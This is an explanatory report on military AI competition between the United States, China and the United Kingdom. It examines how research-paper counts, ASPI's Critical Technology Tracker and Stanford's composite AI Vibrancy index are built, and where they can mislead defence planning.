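# Military AI competition between the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and the use of national AI rankings in defence planning

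## Military AI in the United States, China and the United Kingdom

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, for paperwork and logistics as well as intelligence analysis, target selection and weapons that steer themselves. The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and both are bringing it into their forces, as is the United Kingdom, a much smaller power and an American ally. Governments and their advisers often use national AI rankings to argue for spending on military AI. These rankings order countries by one measure of AI activity, such as research papers or investment, or by several combined. Most of this activity is civilian, so the rankings' value as a guide to military strength is open to dispute.

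### What armed forces do with AI

Office work probably has more users than any other military use of AI. The Pentagon, the US defence department (which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025), runs GenAI.mil, a secure platform on which its staff can use commercial chatbots. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026) that at the start of September 2026 the platform was adding ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini, for 3 million military and civilian workers. Hale reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026) that staff had used the platform to write reports to Congress, and that it had 1.5 million users in June. By late September more than 2 million people were using it in a single week, according to Graham in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million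 users in one week* (2026).

Intelligence analysts often have more material than they can read or watch. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence set aside £20 million over four years for AI to help with the large volumes of data from underwater surveillance, while the Royal Navy is trying to track Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. According to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though nobody had confirmed what Claude did there.

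The British Army has Project ASGARD, an AI-enabled digital system for selecting targets. The Ministry of Defence is also building a wider network, the Digital Targeting Web, to connect what it calls sensors, deciders and effectors. A sensor, such as a drone's camera, picks up a possible target. Software passes the information and the options for attack to whoever must decide how to respond, and the order then goes to the gun, missile or aircraft that will carry it out. The ministry wants British forces to strike faster than their adversaries can.

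The Royal Air Force's autonomous StormShroud drone helps the pilots of F-35B and Typhoon jets by "blinding enemy radars", in the words of a caption in Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026). Grantland and colleagues describe Chinese experiments in which AI coordinates dozens of machines in one attack, including flying drones and ground robots called "robot wolves".

The consequences of error differ enormously across this range of military uses. Someone can fix a mistake in a draft report to Congress in an afternoon, but misidentifying a target can kill the wrong people. A single national total for "military AI" counts both uses together.

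### Why the technology comes from civilian firms and universities

Armed forces used to pay for much of the leading work in computing. Cold War military contracts contributed a good deal to the development of semiconductors, satellite navigation and the internet, according to a paper for the British think tank Chatham House (Bego, 2026). AI has mostly moved from commercial companies to the armed forces instead, and the most obvious reason is how much those companies spend. The largest American cloud companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, close to the $336 billion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates China spent on its entire military that year.

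The technology is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. A language model that can summarise a contract can, with some adaptation, summarise intercepted messages, and Bego describes militaries fitting commercial models into systems for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Universities train the researchers and publish much of the underlying work where any army can read it. The war in Ukraine removed many of the remaining doubts about commercial equipment, since cheap, disposable drones and the Starlink satellite network proved useful in combat.

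Civilian companies can attach conditions to the technology that militaries depend on. Anthropic's terms of use forbid using Claude for violent ends, which caused friction with the Pentagon after the Maduro operation. China tries to bring its civilian and military sectors closer through military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. In early 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed an autonomous combat vehicle that runs on a model from DeepSeek, a civilian AI company.

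A count of civilian AI papers or models is only an indirect indicator of military potential, because an army still has to buy the technology, adapt it, test it and train people to use it. This process is called adoption, and a country can be good at research but slow at adoption, or the reverse.

### The three countries compared

SIPRI's figures are the best starting point for a comparison because SIPRI applies one method to every country. The other figures below come from national budgets, which cover different years and measure different things. The American figures are from the US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Chinese one from China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026), and the British ones from the Defence Investment Plan.

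| Country | Military spending in 2025, by SIPRI's count | Latest defence budget | Identifiable AI or autonomy spending | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954bn | $1,450bn (request for 2027) | $102.5bn (request for 2027) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| China | $336bn (estimate) | 1.91tn yuan, or $277bn (2026) | Not itemised in the headline budget total | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
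| United Kingdom | $89bn | £68.3bn (2026/27) | Over £5bn for autonomous systems and £300m for four AI programmes, both over four years | Google DeepMind (London-based, American-owned) |

The American AI figure needs the most care because it is a request, and all of it falls under mandatory funding, which here means money that Congress would have to provide outside its yearly defence bill. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the administration priorities for which the Pentagon chose to request mandatory funding. The figure also covers a broad category. About $53.6 billion is for drones, including $13.5 billion for logistics and $14.4 billion for defences against drones. Another $46 billion is for computing infrastructure.

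The total also changes depending on which programs are counted. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) gives a total of over $74 billion, which combines the drone funding with $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems but excludes computing infrastructure. The trade publication MeriTalk reported $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, which includes the $46 billion for infrastructure but excludes most of the drones. All of these figures describe the same budget request, and a speaker could call any of them US spending on military AI.

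The blank in the Chinese row is not evidence of low spending. Even China's total military spending is uncertain, as SIPRI's estimate for 2025 is about a fifth higher than the Chinese government's own figure for 2026. Dollar totals are also an imperfect measure of military strength, because SIPRI converts at market exchange rates and a dollar pays for more soldiers and engineering hours in China than in the United States.

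The Pentagon requested roughly fifteen times as much for AI and autonomy in one year as Britain plans to spend in four, at mid-2026 exchange rates. The government that published the British plan has since left office, and the UK Ministry of Defence now lists the plan as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026.

### Britain as ally and customer

Britain is an ally and customer of the United States, not the third contestant that a table of the three countries makes it appear to be. The United States outspends it nearly eleven to one. The Ministry of Defence calls the United States Britain's "closest defence and security ally". Britain flies the American F-35 and is buying more, including a version that will let it join NATO's nuclear mission. Britain's best-known AI laboratory belongs to an American company.

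British planners therefore feel pressure both from adversaries, above all Russia, which the Defence Investment Plan describes as the main threat to Britain and its NATO allies, and from the United States. The American pressure could exist even if Britain had no adversary with advanced AI. Washington wants European members of NATO to take on more of their own defence, and British forces expect to fight alongside American ones. If American units come to share targeting data through AI software within seconds, a British unit that cannot connect to that software will be slower than its partners and perhaps a burden to them.

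But the ministry also wants "sovereign" technology, built in Britain, and Bego finds many governments increasingly uneasy about relying on foreign suppliers for AI. Keeping up with the United States by buying American products would increase that reliance.

### Arms race, race framing and security dilemma

People use the word "race" loosely in this field, and three ideas need separating.

An arms race is a build-up in which each rival adds military capability mainly in response to the other. Two countries can both spend more every year without racing if each has its own reasons. Arab News, in *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026), reported that China's build-up "is fueling an arms race in Asia". SIPRI gives this some support, linking Japan's rising budget to worries about China and North Korea, and Taiwan's to tension in the Taiwan Strait. The spending totals are weaker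 evidence of a race between China and the United States. Chinese military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, but in 2025 it took 1.7 per cent of the economy, the same as its average from 2016 to 2024, so it seems to be growing with the economy more than in reaction to the United States. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine. These figures don't rule out a race in AI specifically, since a country could easily shift money towards AI without changing its total spending.

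Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one country will win and the others will lose. It can influence decisions whether or not it is accurate. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. The phrase likens a slowdown to surrendering a weapon to a rival. Bego suggests that the race might be better understood as three parallel ones: to build the most advanced AI, to spread it through the economy, and to find uses for it. China and some smaller countries are better placed in the second and third races than in the first, so which country is ahead depends on which race is meant.

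A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own defence make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. For example, the Pentagon has requested defences against drones for more than 250 sites, a step that Washington sees as purely defensive. A Chinese planner who was counting on drones to deter an American attack would see that deterrent losing value, and might reasonably ask for more drones or more capable ones. American officials would then take the purchase as proof that the defences were necessary. The dilemma can produce an arms race even if neither government wants a war or believes that AI is a contest with a winner.

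It is hard to judge how strongly any of this applies to AI. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for two British ministries, lists "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects among its most important findings.

### From a ranking to a weapon

An argument that leads from a national ranking to a weapon in service has six stages: data, rank, claim of a gap, forecast, budget and deployment. For example, analysts count research papers and rank countries by the total, with China first. An official concludes that the United States is behind, and someone extends the trend to predict that China will lead by 2030. A defence ministry asks for money to prevent this, and the armed forces eventually receive new equipment.

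National AI rankings may mislead defence planners about future military strength. Published papers leave out secret military research, and a different choice of indicators can change the order of countries. A country that leads in published papers may not lead in technology its armed forces can use, and a trend that held for ten years may not continue for another five.

A ranking does not automatically lead to funding either. Officials may cite one to justify a budget they wanted for other reasons, such as the lessons of Ukraine, and legislators may refuse to pay. The Pentagon asked to raise the funding of one office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme. Only $1 billion of the request was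 in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee offered the office an additional $3 billion, as part of $6.2 billion for all drones and counter-drone systems, according to *Defense, 2027*, its summary of the yearly defence bill.

Funding does not guarantee a working system. In introducing the Defence Investment Plan, Britain's defence secretary wrote that 47 of the 49 major projects the government had inherited were late or over budget. China's drone swarms and robot vehicles had not yet been used in combat when Grantland and colleagues reviewed them in April 2026.

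## How countries are ranked by research papers

Research papers are convenient for ranking countries because databases already record who wrote each paper, where the authors work and how often later papers cite it. One of the most detailed rankings is the Critical Technology Tracker, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched in March 2023 with money from the US State Department. It now covers 74 technologies, from machine learning to submarine propulsion. For each one, ASPI calculates every country's share of the world's high-impact papers, meaning the most-cited 10 per cent.

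### From a database search to a rank

Analysts first decide which papers belong to a field. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) used a separate search of the Web of Science database for each technology. A search for small satellites, for example, has to find papers on "micro-satellites" in orbit but exclude cancer research, where the same word means a repeating stretch of DNA. The searches for the first 44 technologies returned 2.2 million papers. ASPI keeps its search terms secret so that nobody can write papers to fit them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the searches. *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, Schmid's study for the Pentagon at the research organisation RAND, published its search for AI papers, which consisted of the phrases "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence".

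Totals depend heavily on which papers are counted as AI research. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports 273,900 Chinese AI papers in 2024. Digital Science, a research technology company, counted only 60,000 AI papers worldwide that year, according to Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). China ranks first in both counts. The larger one probably includes many papers that apply AI to other sciences.

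Analysts then assign papers to countries by the addresses of the authors' institutions, regardless of nationality. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts towards the American total, and one from IBM's Swiss laboratory counts towards Switzerland's.

ASPI splits the credit for papers with authors in several countries. Each author of a five-author paper receives 20 per cent, and an author with two employers gives 10 per cent to each. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives the example of a paper with four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one. The United States gets four-sixths of a paper, and China and France get one-sixth each. In the data shown in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), each of the three countries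 would get a whole paper. That rule favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners.

Analysts set the citation cut-off by comparing each paper only with others from the same year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Schmid found that an AI paper from 2015 needed more than 18 citations to be in the top tenth by August 2019. Germany published 1,060 AI papers in 2015, and 210 of them met that threshold. The cut-off can be much lower for recent papers. For AI papers from 2017 and 2018, Schmid's cut-off was seven citations, and nearly half of the papers had none. A paper can therefore count as "high-impact" because it is cited more than most, without being close to a breakthrough.

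ASPI adds up five years of these papers and ranks countries by their share of the total. The window moves forward a year at a time, so the 2021–2025 results share four of their five years with the 2020–2024 results. Gaida and colleagues calculated a second measure, the H-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. When the two measures rank different countries first, Gaida and colleagues consider the lead too close to call.

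Even with the same papers and the same citations, the order depends on what the analyst chooses to report. Take an invented field in which the world publishes 2,000 papers, of which 200 are high-impact:

| Country | Total papers | High-impact papers | Share of its papers that are high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| B | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 300 | 10 | 3% |

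Country A publishes the most papers, and Country B publishes the most high-impact papers. ASPI's method would rank B first, with 45 per cent of the world's high-impact papers to A's 40 per cent. Country C would come a distant third, although its papers are the most likely to be high-impact.

Times Higher Education found that China published about 41,000 AI papers between 2011 and 2015, compared with 25,500 from the United States, but ranked 34th for citations per paper after adjustment for subject and year. China's position has since improved. Hung finds that its share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025, and that it has recently led in high-impact papers too.

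### What the tracker found

ASPI's March 2026 update, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025, puts China first in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous edition. China took the lead in natural language processing (the field behind chatbots), genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The United States had narrowly led all three. Britain was among the top five countries in 40 technologies, down from 48, which ASPI calls the most significant decline among established research powers. India's count of top-five places rose from 50 to 56 and South Korea's from 32 to 36.

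A headline such as "69 of 74" gives every technology the same weight, however few papers it covers. In the first edition, the search for machine learning returned 526,738 papers and the search for space launch systems returned 871. The United States led in space launch systems with 19.7 per cent of the field's 95 high-impact papers, against 18.2 per cent for the runner-up, a difference of fewer than two papers over five years.

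The countries ranked below the top two often have similar shares of papers. In research on autonomous systems from 2018 to 2022, the fifth-placed country had 3.5 per cent of high-impact papers and the eighth had 2.9 per cent. Britain could have dropped out of the top five in several fields by losing a little of its share, or by keeping the same share while those of India and South Korea grew.

### The monopoly rating

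ASPI also rates each technology for "technology monopoly risk", its measure of how far one country dominates the high-impact research. A high rating requires the leading country to publish at least three times as much high-impact research as its nearest rival and to have at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. A medium rating requires at least twice as much research and at least five institutions. All other technologies are rated low. China published 3.5 times as much high-impact research on drone swarms as its nearest rival from 2018 to 2022, but the technology was rated medium because China had only five of the top ten institutions.

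In March 2026 ASPI gave a high rating to 41 technologies, up from 33, and China led in all of them. Four were in ASPI's AI category, twice as many as before, after machine learning and advanced data analytics were added. Advanced robotics and autonomous systems also rose from medium to high, and ASPI argues that they offer "great military advantage" in combination with AI. Competition in these four newly high-rated technologies had looked much closer in the first edition.

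| Technology | China's share, 2018–2022 | US share, 2018–2022 | Top-ten institutions in China, 2018–2022 | Rating, 2018–2022 | Rating, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 33.2% | 17.9% | 7 | Low | High |
| Advanced data analytics | 31.2% | 15.5% | 8 | Medium | High |
| Advanced robotics | 27.9% | 24.6% | 4 | Low | High |
| Autonomous systems | 26.2% | 21.0% | 3 | Low | High |

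These are surprisingly large changes for periods that overlap by two years. In autonomous systems, China went from a lead of about 1.25 to 1 over the United States to at least 3 to 1, and from three of the top ten institutions to at least eight. Chinese research has grown quickly, and Hung's separate count shows the same trend. But ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page mentions periodic refinements to the search terms. If ASPI refined the robotics search between editions, that could explain some of the change, though nobody outside ASPI can tell how much.

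The half of the rule that counts institutions depends on how analysts group them. ASPI treats the 116 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as one institution and the ten campuses of the University of California as another, but counts each US Department of Energy laboratory separately. A different grouping could change how many of the top ten institutions are Chinese, which could change some of the ratings.

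Small numbers are a problem here too. The first edition gave a medium rating to "AI algorithms and hardware accelerators", where China had 36.6 per cent of high-impact papers and the United States 13.3 per cent. The field had only 229 such papers, so China had about 84 and the United States about 30.

The word "monopoly" also overstates the evidence. A company with a monopoly can refuse to sell, whereas anyone can read a published paper. Gaida and colleagues argue that a country with most of the leading researchers is more likely to make a breakthrough first and then control the products that follow. That is plausible where the skills are hard to learn from a paper, but the rating doesn't measure control over products.

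### The AUKUS comparison

ASPI has applied the same method to defence. AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its "Pillar 2" covers joint work on advanced military technology. In June 2023, ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* compared countries across 23 technologies that it considered important to this work, and China led in 19. Its lead was largest in detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. China had 73.3 per cent of the high-impact research in this field and the United States had 14.1 per cent. In autonomous underwater vehicles, the top ten institutions were all Chinese.

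Combining the shares of the three AUKUS countries put them first in eight technologies instead of four, including autonomous systems (29.6 per cent to China's 26.2) and advanced robotics (33.0 to 27.9). By March 2026 they had lost the lead in both fields. A high rating for China rules out an AUKUS lead, because no three countries together can match one that publishes more than three times as much as its nearest rival.

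The national totals also partly reflect researchers' movement between countries. Across the 23 technologies in the comparison, 14.2 per cent of the high-impact authors working in China had done their postgraduate training in an AUKUS country.

### Two other ways of counting

Schmid designed a quick method that the Pentagon could apply to almost any technology. It has four measures:

- **High-impact publications:** papers in the top tenth by citations, as in ASPI's tracker.
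- **Network density:** the number of research collaborations between a country's organisations, divided by the number possible. With *n* organisations, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs are possible.
- **Quality-adjusted patents:** the number of patents, multiplied by the average number of countries in which that nation's inventors file each patent and divided by the world average. Filing abroad costs money, so inventors tend to do it only for patents they think valuable.
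- **Organisational capacity:** the number of organisations that published a paper plus the number that obtained a patent.

Schmid tried the method on AI, using data from 2017 and 2018 for nine countries chosen by the Pentagon:

| Country | High-impact publications | Network density | Quality-adjusted patents | Organisational capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
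| China | 2nd | 5th | 1st | 2nd |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 2nd | 6th | 7th |

After the quality adjustment, China's AI patent count fell from 18,646 to 14,875, while America's rose from 3,442 to 5,091. Schmid chose not to combine the four results. Composite indexes, such as Stanford University's, merge many indicators into a single score, and Schmid cites research showing that the choice of weights can change the order of countries. Separate results also show that Britain was strong in research and collaboration but weak in patents, which a single middling rank would have hidden.

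Schmid's count gave the United States 2,005 high-impact AI papers and China 1,033. ASPI's figures for machine learning from 2018 to 2022 put China ahead by almost two to one. Both used Web of Science. China's growth over those years explains part of the difference, but the searches were also very different. Schmid's search for two phrases found about 41,000 papers published over two years, while ASPI's search found more than half a million over five. In 2023, an official could have cited either result as evidence of which country led in AI.

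A 2025 study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science, looked only at AI and used the company's own database, Dimensions. According to a summary by Ellis, the company's media manager, China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and received over 40 per cent of the world's citations. It had 30,000 active AI researchers and 156 institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers that year. Hook describes Britain as "small but globally impactful" because its papers attract a lot of attention relative to their number. The study also found that China was the leading research partner of the United States, Britain and the EU, which makes it harder to treat the totals as measures of competing national efforts. Hook nevertheless compares AI to energy and military capability as a strategic national asset.

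### Citations from home

All of these measures except the simple totals and network density rely on a judgement of quality, which for papers comes from citations. Researchers tend to cite others from their own country. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, examined 3.75 million articles published in leading journals across 20 scientific fields between 2000 and 2021. Chinese articles received 57.2 per cent of their citations from China, and American articles 37.1 per cent of theirs from the United States.

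A large country would receive many citations from home even if its researchers did not favour each other's work, because it has so many researchers. Qiu and colleagues allow for this by subtracting each country's share of the world's papers from its share of home citations. China produced about 15 per cent of the papers, which leaves a home bias of 42.3 percentage points. The United States had a home bias of 15.9 points. China's bias was the largest of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, and it had grown since 2000.

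They then reduced each country's home citations to the level expected for its size. China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and from 14th to 20th in citations per paper. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Chinese researchers may feel pressure to cite senior colleagues who influence grants and promotions, but they did not test this explanation.

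Home bias can distort a ranking more when the ranking is based on a cut-off. Only a tenth of papers can be in the top tenth, so each paper that home citations lift into it pushes another out. In the invented example above, if researchers in country A lifted ten of their colleagues' papers into the top tenth and displaced ten from country B, A would rise from 80 to 90 and B would fall from 90 to 80, reversing their order.

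This adjustment probably does not overturn the largest leads in ASPI's results. It removes about 42 per cent of China's citations and 16 per cent of America's. If it had the same effect on high-impact papers, which is a crude assumption, a Chinese lead of three to one would shrink to about two to one. China would still be first, but it would lose many of its high monopoly ratings, and some of its narrower leads might disappear.

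The adjustment may also be too harsh for AI today. Qiu and colleagues studied all of science over two decades, and a total that starts in 2000 favours countries that were already strong then. By 2021 China was publishing 42.5 per cent of the articles in leading computer science journals, a share calculated without counting citations to individual articles. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that China now challenges the United States and the EU even in citations from abroad and international collaborations, and will probably overtake them. But it also finds that China had strong research ties with only 17 countries in 2017–2021, compared with 46 for the United States.

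ASPI's data are also biased in the other direction, because about 98.7 per cent of the papers in the first edition were in English. Gaida and colleagues acknowledge that this may slightly understate research from China, Japan, Germany and France.

### Research that nobody publishes

Gaida and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much classified research governments and companies do, or how good it is. Schmid warns that the RAND method may be inaccurate in fields such as nuclear engineering, where much of the progress is secret. Schmid's measures also do not count technology that a country buys or steals, although nuclear weapons and rockets spread partly in those ways after the Second World War.

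Leaving out unpublished research could affect the United States' ranking more than China's. Hung cites evidence that leading American AI researchers have moved from universities to technology companies, whose work is less likely to appear in publication databases. America's share of papers can therefore fall even if its researchers do as much work as ever. Companies do publish some research, and Google was the world's top institution for natural language processing in the first edition of ASPI's ranking, but they have an obvious reason to keep valuable new methods secret.

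Some Chinese military research is public. China's National University of Defense Technology was the top institution in ASPI's 2023 comparison for electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio. China had 46.5 per cent of the high-impact papers in that field and the United States had 14.3 per cent. If American work on jamming happens mostly inside defence contractors and classified laboratories, as seems likely, the gap in papers exaggerates the gap in knowledge, by an amount nobody can work out from public data.

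### Aircraft engines and the case for a lead indicator

Aircraft engines are the clearest example of a country leading in research papers but not in equipment. China produced 48.5 per cent of the high-impact research on advanced engines from 2018 to 2022, more than four times the American share. By 2025 its share was about 75 per cent, up from almost nothing in 2005, according to ASPI's FAQ page. But in 2023 Gaida and colleagues noted reports that Chinese-made jet engines were unreliable, and that China relied entirely on American and Swedish companies for the steel in high-performance engine bearings. Designing a better engine takes different skills from manufacturing thousands of parts that survive years of extreme heat and stress.

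Gaida and colleagues think China's research lead probably reflects a drive to fix this weakness, and they saw signs of progress. So a country can rank first for research in a field because it is trying to catch up. In electric batteries, by contrast, China leads in manufacturing and supply as well as research. The research rank alone does not show whether a country is catching up or already ahead.

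ASPI replies to this objection that the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research effort, not its current level of technology, and that research indicates where its technology will be later. Gaida and colleagues cite China's 2021 test of a nuclear-capable hypersonic weapon, which reportedly surprised American intelligence. They argue that it would have been less surprising to anyone following China's research on engines and heat-resistant materials. The example is weaker than it looks because they chose it after the event, and because the weapon was a glide vehicle, which has no engine of its own after its rocket releases it.

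They also point to a link between research and inventions. Patents cite 80 per cent of the papers in the top 0.01 per cent by citations, 60 per cent in the top 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent in the top 1 per cent. But the link weakens quickly as the citation threshold drops, and the tracker's threshold is the top 10 per cent.

Heavy research is a reasonable early sign of ambition, and a defence ministry should not ignore a rival that has gone from almost no engine research to three-quarters of the world's best-cited work in 20 years. But the tracker does not estimate how long that research will take to produce a better engine, or how likely it is to do so. ASPI's commentary sometimes goes further than its data. In March 2026 it wrote that in many critical fields the question was "no longer how to compete, but how to avoid future technology dependency". A planner would need evidence about factories,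 suppliers and tested equipment before accepting that. ASPI is working on adding patents to the tracker, which are one step closer to products than papers are.

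## How several indicators become one national score

A composite index covers several kinds of AI activity, whereas a count of research papers covers one. It rescales different indicators and averages them into one score for each country. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs one of the best-known, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, and publishes its formulas and weights. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the "level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country" and compares 36 countries on 42 indicators. For 2023 the United States came first with 70.06 points, China second with 40.17 and Britain third with 27.21. The American lead is large, even though China leads most rankings by research papers.

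The tool's 42 indicators cover things such as research papers, investment in start-ups, university courses, laws and social media posts, but none measures military capability. The tool has no data on defence spending, weapons, military users of AI or tests of military systems. It does not cover civilian adoption well either. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries.

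### From 42 indicators to one number

The indicators come in different units. Investment is in dollars and internet speed in megabits per second, while the indicator for a national AI strategy is a simple yes or no. Stanford's team puts them all on one scale by min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

*x* = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

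American AI start-ups attracted $67.22 billion of private investment in 2023, and Chinese start-ups attracted the second-highest total, $7.76 billion. If the lowest country's total was close to zero, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China scores about 11.5.

The team then sorts the indicators into eight groups, which it calls pillars, and takes a weighted average within each one. The weight *w* of an indicator can be anything from 0 to 10:

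*p* = sum of (*w* × *x*) ÷ sum of *w*

The last step does the same with the pillars. Each pillar score *p* has its own weight *W*, and the result *V* is the country's final score:

*V* = sum of (*W* × *p*) ÷ sum of *W*

To score 100, a country would have to lead the world in every indicator that carries any weight. The pillar weights add up to 35:

| Pillar | Examples of indicators | Number of indicators | Weight | Share of total |
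|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Papers, patents, notable models | 13 | 10 | 28.6% |
| Economy | Investment, hiring, new companies | 10 | 8 | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | Supercomputers, internet speed | 4 | 6 | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | AI strategy, laws, mentions in parliament | 3 | 4 | 11.4% |
| Responsible AI | Conference papers on topics such as fairness and privacy | 6 | 2 | 5.7% |
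| Education | AI degree courses in English | 2 | 2 | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | Amount and tone of social media posts | 3 | 2 | 5.7% |
| Diversity | Balance of women and men with AI skills | 1 | 1 | 2.9% |

A weighted average allows strength in one pillar to make up for weakness in another. A country that loses 10 points on infrastructure can restore its total by gaining 15 points on policy and governance, because the two pillars have weights of 6/35 and 4/35. That may be acceptable in a broad measure of national activity, but extra laws cannot replace computers that an army lacks.

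### What the weights reward

Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each chose a set of weights, and the tool uses the median of their choices. They considered both the importance of each subject and the quality of the data. They thought education and responsible AI were fairly important, but gave both a low weight because the data covered some countries better than others. Infrastructure got a weight of 6 partly because the team had no figures on data centres. A low weight can therefore mean that a subject matters little or that Stanford could not measure it well. Three indicators, including the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, have a weight of zero, so only 39 of the 42 affect the score.

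The number of indicators in a pillar also matters. Research and development has the largest weight, but 11 indicators share it, whereas only four share the weight for infrastructure. Multiplying an indicator's share of its pillar by the pillar's share of the total gives the most points that a country can earn from it:

| Indicator | Calculation | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of supercomputers | 10/37 × 6/35 | 4.6 |
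| Having a national AI strategy | 10/26 × 4/35 | 4.4 |
| Internet speed | 8/37 × 6/35 | 3.7 |
| Notable machine learning models | 9/70 × 10/35 | 3.7 |
| Private investment in AI | 10/63 × 8/35 | 3.6 |
| AI journal papers | 8/70 × 10/35 | 3.3 |
| Balance of women and men with AI skills | 10/10 × 1/35 | 2.9 |
| Mentions of AI in parliament | 6/26 × 4/35 | 2.6 |

Publishing a national AI strategy therefore adds more to a country's score than leading the world in private investment. As long as at least one of the 36 countries has no strategy, publishing one earns the full 4.4 points, regardless of what it contains or whether anyone carries it out.

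Min-max normalisation makes this imbalance worse for countries in the middle of the ranking. The United States is so far ahead in investment that every other country scores less than 12 out of 100. China's second place adds only about 0.4 points to its overall score, and the countries below it gain even less. They can gain far more from indicators where no country is so far ahead. Investment and leading models are probably better measures of a country's AI industry than internet speed, but they have little effect on which country comes third or tenth.

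The method also makes each country's score depend on the leading country's result. If American investment doubled and Chinese investment stayed the same, China's score for investment would fall by about half. A planner who saw only the total might think that Chinese AI had become weaker.

### Filling in missing data

When a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford fills the gap with the median, the middle value among countries with data. When no country has data for an indicator, the tool shares its weight among the other indicators, as happened in 2023 with exports of semiconductor parts.

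The effect of filling a gap with the median depends on why the figure is missing. The tool had supercomputer data for 27 of the 36 countries in 2023, taken from the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines. If the other nine were missing because they had no machine on the list, the tool credited each of them with the median number for countries that did, and they could score higher than a country with just one.

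Seven of China's 42 values were missing for 2023, compared with one each for the United States and Britain. Filling a gap with the median understates China where it is above average and overstates it where it is below. Russia had 19 missing values, so nearly half of its profile was estimated or left out. It fell short of Stanford's usual requirement of 70 per cent data coverage, but Fattorini and colleagues kept it and five other countries in the ranking because of their strategic importance, and they advise caution about the results. The tool is therefore less reliable for Russia, a British defence planner's main concern, than for China or the United States.

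### Britain, India and mentions in Parliament

India came fourth for 2023 with 25.54 points, 1.67 behind Britain. Britain's Parliament mentioned AI more often that year than any other legislature in the data, so Britain scored 100 on that indicator. The points it earned were:

100 × 4/35 × 6/26 ≈ 2.64

Britain's lead over India is therefore smaller than its gain from this one first place. The indicator counts mentions of AI, so a member of Parliament who warns that AI is dangerous adds as much to the score as a minister who announces a new supercomputer. Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, which probably gave Parliament more reason to discuss the subject.

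Third place was sensitive to this one minor indicator, but India would not necessarily have come third without it. India would also lose whatever points it earned from its own parliament. The two remaining policy indicators, having a strategy and passing AI laws, would each rise from 10/26 of the pillar to half of it. Britain has a strategy and tied for second place in passing AI laws, so it would recover some of the points it lost. If its strategy scored 100, Britain would lose at most about 1.3 points, which is less than its lead over India. India would then overtake it only if India's own score rose, which might happen if Indian legislators seldom mention AI.

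The same 2.64 points are more than Britain earned from private investment and notable models combined. China ranked second in both, so Britain could have earned no more than China did, which was about 0.4 points for investment and 0.9 for models. Britain also led in the number of AI degree courses taught in English, which was also worth 2.64 points. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the education data favour English-speaking countries.

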